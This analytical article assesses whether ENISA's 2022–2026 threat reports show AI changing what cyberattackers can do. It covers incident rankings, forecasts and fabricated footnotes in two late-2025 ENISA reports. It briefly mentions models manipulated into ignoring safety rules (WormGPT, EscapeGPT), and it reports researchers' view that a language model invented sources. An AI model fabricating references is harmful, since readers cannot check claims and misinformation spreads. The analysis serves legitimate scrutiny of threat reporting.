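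FraudGPT reappears in the 2025 report, alongside similar tools called WormGPT and EscapeGPT. These are models that someone has retrained, or has manipulated into ignoring their safety rules. ENISA wrote that attackers had been observed using such models to automate social engineering and develop malicious tools faster. This goes further than the body of the 2024 report, but the passage that Security Affairs quotes includes no example of an attack in which the tools made a difference.

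In the published highlights of its 2026 report, ENISA expects attackers to increasingly use emerging AI models. The highlights contain no mention of AI in phishing or fraud, and no new figure to replace the 80%.

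## Did the reports show that AI had changed what attackers could do?

The 2022 to 2024 reports show that attackers had begun to use AI, but contain little evidence that it had changed what attackers could do. The main exception is the $25 million fraud against Arup, which depended on fake video of the deceived employee's colleagues.

A change in attacker capability could take four forms:

- attackers carry out more attacks
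- their attacks are more convincing
- people with little skill or money manage attacks that used to be beyond them
- attackers do something that nobody could do without AI

Each needs its own kind of evidence. For example, incident counts might show that attacks are increasing, but not that they have become more convincing.

ENISA's incident data could not show any of these effects, because none of the overview chapters classifies incidents by AI use. Readers of the 2024 report cannot tell how many of its 11,079 incidents involved AI.

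### More attacks

In the summary of its 2023 report, ENISA wrote that social engineering attacks "grew significantly in 2023", with AI and new techniques emerging. ENISA mentioned AI alongside the growth but did not say that AI caused any of it, and the sentence contains no wording about likelihood.

For attacks in general, ENISA pointed to causes other than AI. In 2022 it named the war in Ukraine as the main reason for the rise in denial-of-service attacks. In 2023 it described new hacktivist groups and a surge in ransomware, and in 2024 it cited regional conflicts and major events such as the European elections. ENISA attributed the rise of one prominent ransomware group, Cl0p, to its use of two zero-days (software flaws exploited before a fix exists), though the timing of the ransomware surge, in the first half of 2023 and soon after ChatGPT's release, might suggest a link to AI.

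Even a rise in AI-assisted incidents would be hard to interpret. CERT-EU found that cybercrime made up a growing share of the activity it recorded in 2025, partly because it had expanded its own monitoring with automation and AI. Defenders who use AI can therefore record more attacks even if attackers do nothing differently.

### More convincing attacks

ENISA's claims about AI covered, among other things, "almost impossible to distinguish" fakes in 2022, the wordy emails Darktrace reported in 2023 and the Arup fraud in 2024. The best test of whether AI helped attackers is their success rate. If 10 of every 1,000 people fall for a phishing email written by a person and 20 fall for one written by a chatbot, AI has doubled that rate. ENISA didn't cite such a comparison for its AI claims, and it couldn't make one from its incident list because few people publicise phishing emails that fail.

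By 2025 ENISA was publishing some information about outcomes. It found that about 27% of recorded phishing cases led to an intrusion, while the outcome of the other 73% was unclear. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 27% to 100%, so phishing could become much more effective without the change appearing in ENISA's data.

### Less skilled attackers

A beginner did not need AI to carry out a serious attack. In its 2024 report, ENISA wrote that unskilled users could pay for denial-of-service attacks and that criminals could rent ransomware. Phishing services commonly included ways around multi-factor authentication, the extra login step meant to make a stolen password useless. In 2025, ENISA described one such service, Darcula, which imitated more than 200 organisations and had customers targeting victims in over 100 countries.

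These services make it hard to isolate the effect of AI. If a newcomer runs a successful phishing campaign, the success might be due to a chatbot, a rented kit or both. To tell which, an analyst would need to know who the attacker was and what that person could do before. But ENISA acknowledged in 2024 that a significant majority of its recorded events had no known attacker.

One possible case is FunkSec, a ransomware group that emerged in late 2024. ENISA cited a Check Point article as a source on AI in malware development, and the article's web address includes a description of FunkSec as an alleged top ransomware group "powered by AI". But in its passage on AI, ENISA did not explain what the group could do with AI that it could not do without it.

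### New kinds of attack

ENISA came closest to answering whether AI had changed what attackers could do in a passage on state groups in its 2024 report. It wrote that the main danger lay "not in entirely new risks" but in AI's capacity to improve existing techniques. The examples support this, since state groups used chatbots to write scripts, help with phishing, look for software flaws and research targets, all of which they already did without them.

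The Arup fraud is harder to classify. Fraudsters had long posed as executives to get employees to send money, but the method was new, since the criminals could hardly have staged that video call without AI.

ENISA did not say how likely it thought a larger change was. Many sections of the 2024 chapter on attackers include a forecast with a stated likelihood. For example, ENISA considered it "very likely" that criminals would make more use of techniques for evading detection, and "almost certain" that information-stealing programs would remain a problem. The chapter's two sections on AI contain no such forecast, and use "likely" only in discussing whether a language model wrote certain scripts.

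### The ranking of threats

The threats leading ENISA's rankings hardly changed, although one might expect different threats to lead if AI had transformed cyberattacks. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026* (ENISA, 2026), which describes the threats of 2025, allows a comparison across five editions.

| Edition | Leading threats | Share of incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 report | Ransomware and threats to availability | Not stated |
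| 2023 report | Ransomware and denial of service | Nearly half together |
| 2024 report | Denial of service, then ransomware | More than half together |
| 2025 report | Denial of service | 76.7% |
| 2026 report | Denial of service | 51.3% |

Ransomware does not appear in the last two rows because ENISA changed its categories. In the 2025 report, for example, it counted ransomware under intrusions, which made up 17.8% of incidents. Phishing was already the most common way for attackers to get in in the 2022 report, before ChatGPT existed, and it was again in 2023. In 2025, ENISA put phishing's share at about 60%.

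AI could have a large effect on attacks without changing their ranking. Suppose a year has 400 denial-of-service attacks, 300 ransomware attacks and 100 social engineering attacks. The order stays the same if AI doubles social engineering attacks to 200, or if it makes every type of attack 50% more common. ENISA also still counts a phishing email as one attack if AI makes it twice as persuasive.

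Denial-of-service attacks, the leading threat, are poor evidence of whether attackers use AI, because overloading a website takes no persuasive writing. Hacktivists carry out most of these attacks and often announce them, so the attacks are easy to count. ENISA judged in 2025 that the attacks' overall impact was very low.

A change in ENISA's threat ranking would not prove that AI was responsible. Ransomware was clearly first in the 2021 report, and by 2022 threats to availability had joined it at the top. That change came before ChatGPT's release, and ENISA attributed the rise in denial-of-service attacks mainly to the war in Ukraine.

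### What others concluded at the time

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a more definite forecast in January 2024. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, it judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It expected the increase to come from improvements to existing techniques. It also expected AI to help novices gain access to systems and gather information, while the most sophisticated uses would remain limited to well-resourced attackers and were unlikely before 2025.

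In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft described how five state-linked groups had used OpenAI's models. OpenAI concluded in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* that GPT-4 offered only limited help with hacking beyond what existing tools could do. Microsoft reported in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* that it had not yet seen particularly novel attacks that relied on AI.

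ENISA's 2024 judgement that AI was improving existing techniques agrees with those of the NCSC, OpenAI and Microsoft, but it doesn't independently confirm them, because ENISA cited all three in its passage on state groups. The NCSC relied partly on classified intelligence, which outsiders can't examine. OpenAI and Microsoft could see what the groups typed into the models, but they sell AI products and have an interest in presenting misuse as manageable.

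The NCSC's forecast was more useful to a security planner than ENISA's because it gave a probability and a deadline, and covered volume, quality, novices and advanced attacks separately. Readers could later check which parts had come true.

### Warning on thin evidence

ENISA has good reason to warn before the evidence is conclusive, because evidence arrives slowly. ENISA noted in 2025 that espionage campaigns typically become public six months to more than four years late. If ENISA had waited for proof that criminals could fake a convincing video call, it would have issued its warning after the losses.

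ENISA published its forecast about live deepfakes in October 2023, and news of the Arup fraud broke the following February. A company that had responded to the forecast by making staff confirm large payments through a known phone number would have been better protected against this kind of fraud. The rule also guards against fraudsters who imitate the boss by email, so it would have been worth adopting even if the forecast had been wrong.

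Warnings about AI can also lead organisations to spend limited security budgets on deepfake detection instead of routine work such as installing software updates. ENISA wrote in 2024 that effective, prioritised patching could prevent a large number of incidents, or at least make them much harder to carry out. Weak claims can also seem better supported as people repeat them. For example, a company might quote ENISA on the growing AI threat, a journalist might quote the company, and a researcher might later cite the article as new evidence.

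An early warning is easiest to justify when the agency presents it as a forecast and the precaution takes little effort and is useful anyway. ENISA's statement about live deepfakes met both conditions. Its 2024 claim that hackers were already creating ransomware with generative AI did not meet the first, because ENISA presented it as fact.

### Faulty references in two reports from late 2025

Readers need ENISA's footnotes to check its claims. heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, citing the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, describes fabricated sources in two ENISA reports from October and November 2025. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, became suspicious when footnote links did not work. In one report, 26 of 492 footnotes (about 5%) were wrong.

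Some of these addresses looked invented, though genuine links can also break when a company reorganises its website. One supposedly led to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group and contained the name APT29, but Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard. The researchers concluded that a language model had probably made up the false sources.

The report with 492 footnotes is almost certainly the 2025 Threat Landscape report, which has that many and came out in October. According to its change log, ENISA edited the references in December 2025 and January 2026.

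ENISA took responsibility for what it called "deficiencies". According to heise online, it blamed human errors and said it had allowed AI to make "minor editorial revisions". This explanation is incomplete, because a minor revision should not create a new source. Either the AI did more than ENISA intended or nobody checked its changes. Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, said a single click would have revealed the problem.

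Readers cannot check a claim against a false footnote, though the claim may still be true. ENISA states in the 2026 report that it used AI "in a limited capacity" to help collect and process data, that experts reviewed the results, and that the report contains no AI-generated content. It also states that all the references were accessible when the report was published.

The finding does not concern the 2022 to 2024 editions and isn't evidence that they contain invented sources. Their AI claims are weak because some of the real sources ENISA cites don't support what it wrote.

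### ENISA's view of capability in 2025 and 2026

In a section of its 2025 report headed "Predictable use of AI", ENISA wrote that attackers in earlier years had tried to use consumer AI tools to improve existing operations "rather than achieve breakthrough capabilities". This is close to its cautious view in 2024 and far from the "infinite" disinformation it described in 2022.

ENISA was more concerned about malicious AI systems that do not depend on a commercial chatbot. It said these had emerged since the beginning of 2025 and gave Xanthorox AI as its example. Such tools run on local servers, beyond any AI company's control. ENISA judged that they "likely" indicate a move towards customised tools, but it also called them "allegedly" stand-alone, and its only source for Xanthorox was a page on a training company's website.

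ENISA had better evidence about state groups because it could now cite Google as well as OpenAI on how Chinese, Iranian and North Korean groups used the companies' models. The groups mostly used them to help with research. One group, Famous Chollima, used AI to create convincing LinkedIn profiles and to communicate with the organisations it targeted. AI could help such a group maintain more false identities at once, though ENISA did not say how many the group ran with or without AI.

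The most serious political event that ENISA linked to AI was the annulment of the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election. Romania's intelligence agencies had presented findings about Russian-linked operations, including alleged cyberattacks and coordinated social media campaigns with AI-driven misinformation. ENISA did not separate AI's contribution from the rest of the campaign.

A stronger claim about capability came in 2026 and concerned software flaws. When a company discloses a flaw and releases a fix, customers need time to install it, and attackers use that time to work out how to exploit the flaw. ENISA had already found in 2025 that attackers were exploiting flaws within days of disclosure, but its report's summary did not attribute this speed to AI.

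ENISA (2026) did make that connection in July 2026, when it wrote in a paper on cybersecurity in the "frontier AI era" that the most advanced models were shortening the whole process from discovering a flaw to exploiting it. CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the frontier AI era* (2026) reports that, according to ENISA's paper, open-weight models, which anyone can download, may reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months.

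By 2026, ENISA's concerns went well beyond those in its 2022 to 2024 reports. An attacker who can exploit a flaw before most organisations have installed the fix can break into systems that would otherwise have been safe. The evidence behind ENISA's concerns had also changed, from advertisements for criminal tools, the style of emails and a few cases of fraud to the abilities of the models themselves.

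Incident data show that attackers exploit software flaws in many serious incidents, but not how much AI has helped them. Exploited flaws caused seven of the nine significant incidents that CERT-EU handled in 2025. ENISA's 2026 report gives a figure of 60.4% for the exploitation of flaws to gain unauthorised access, but the wording is ambiguous. If exploitation accounted for 60.4% of unauthorised access, its share had probably risen sharply since the 2025 report, which put it at 21.3% of initial access. If instead 60.4% of exploitation cases led to unauthorised access, the figure is slightly below the nearly 70% that led to intrusions in the 2025 report.

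ENISA also reports the "continued integration" of AI into attacks by criminals, state groups and information manipulators. This describes how widely they use AI, not what they gain from it. Faster exploitation should be easier to measure than more persuasive phishing, because the disclosure of a flaw and the first known attack on it both have dates. ENISA could compare the gap between those dates before and after the new models appeared, and check whether the gap was already shrinking before then.
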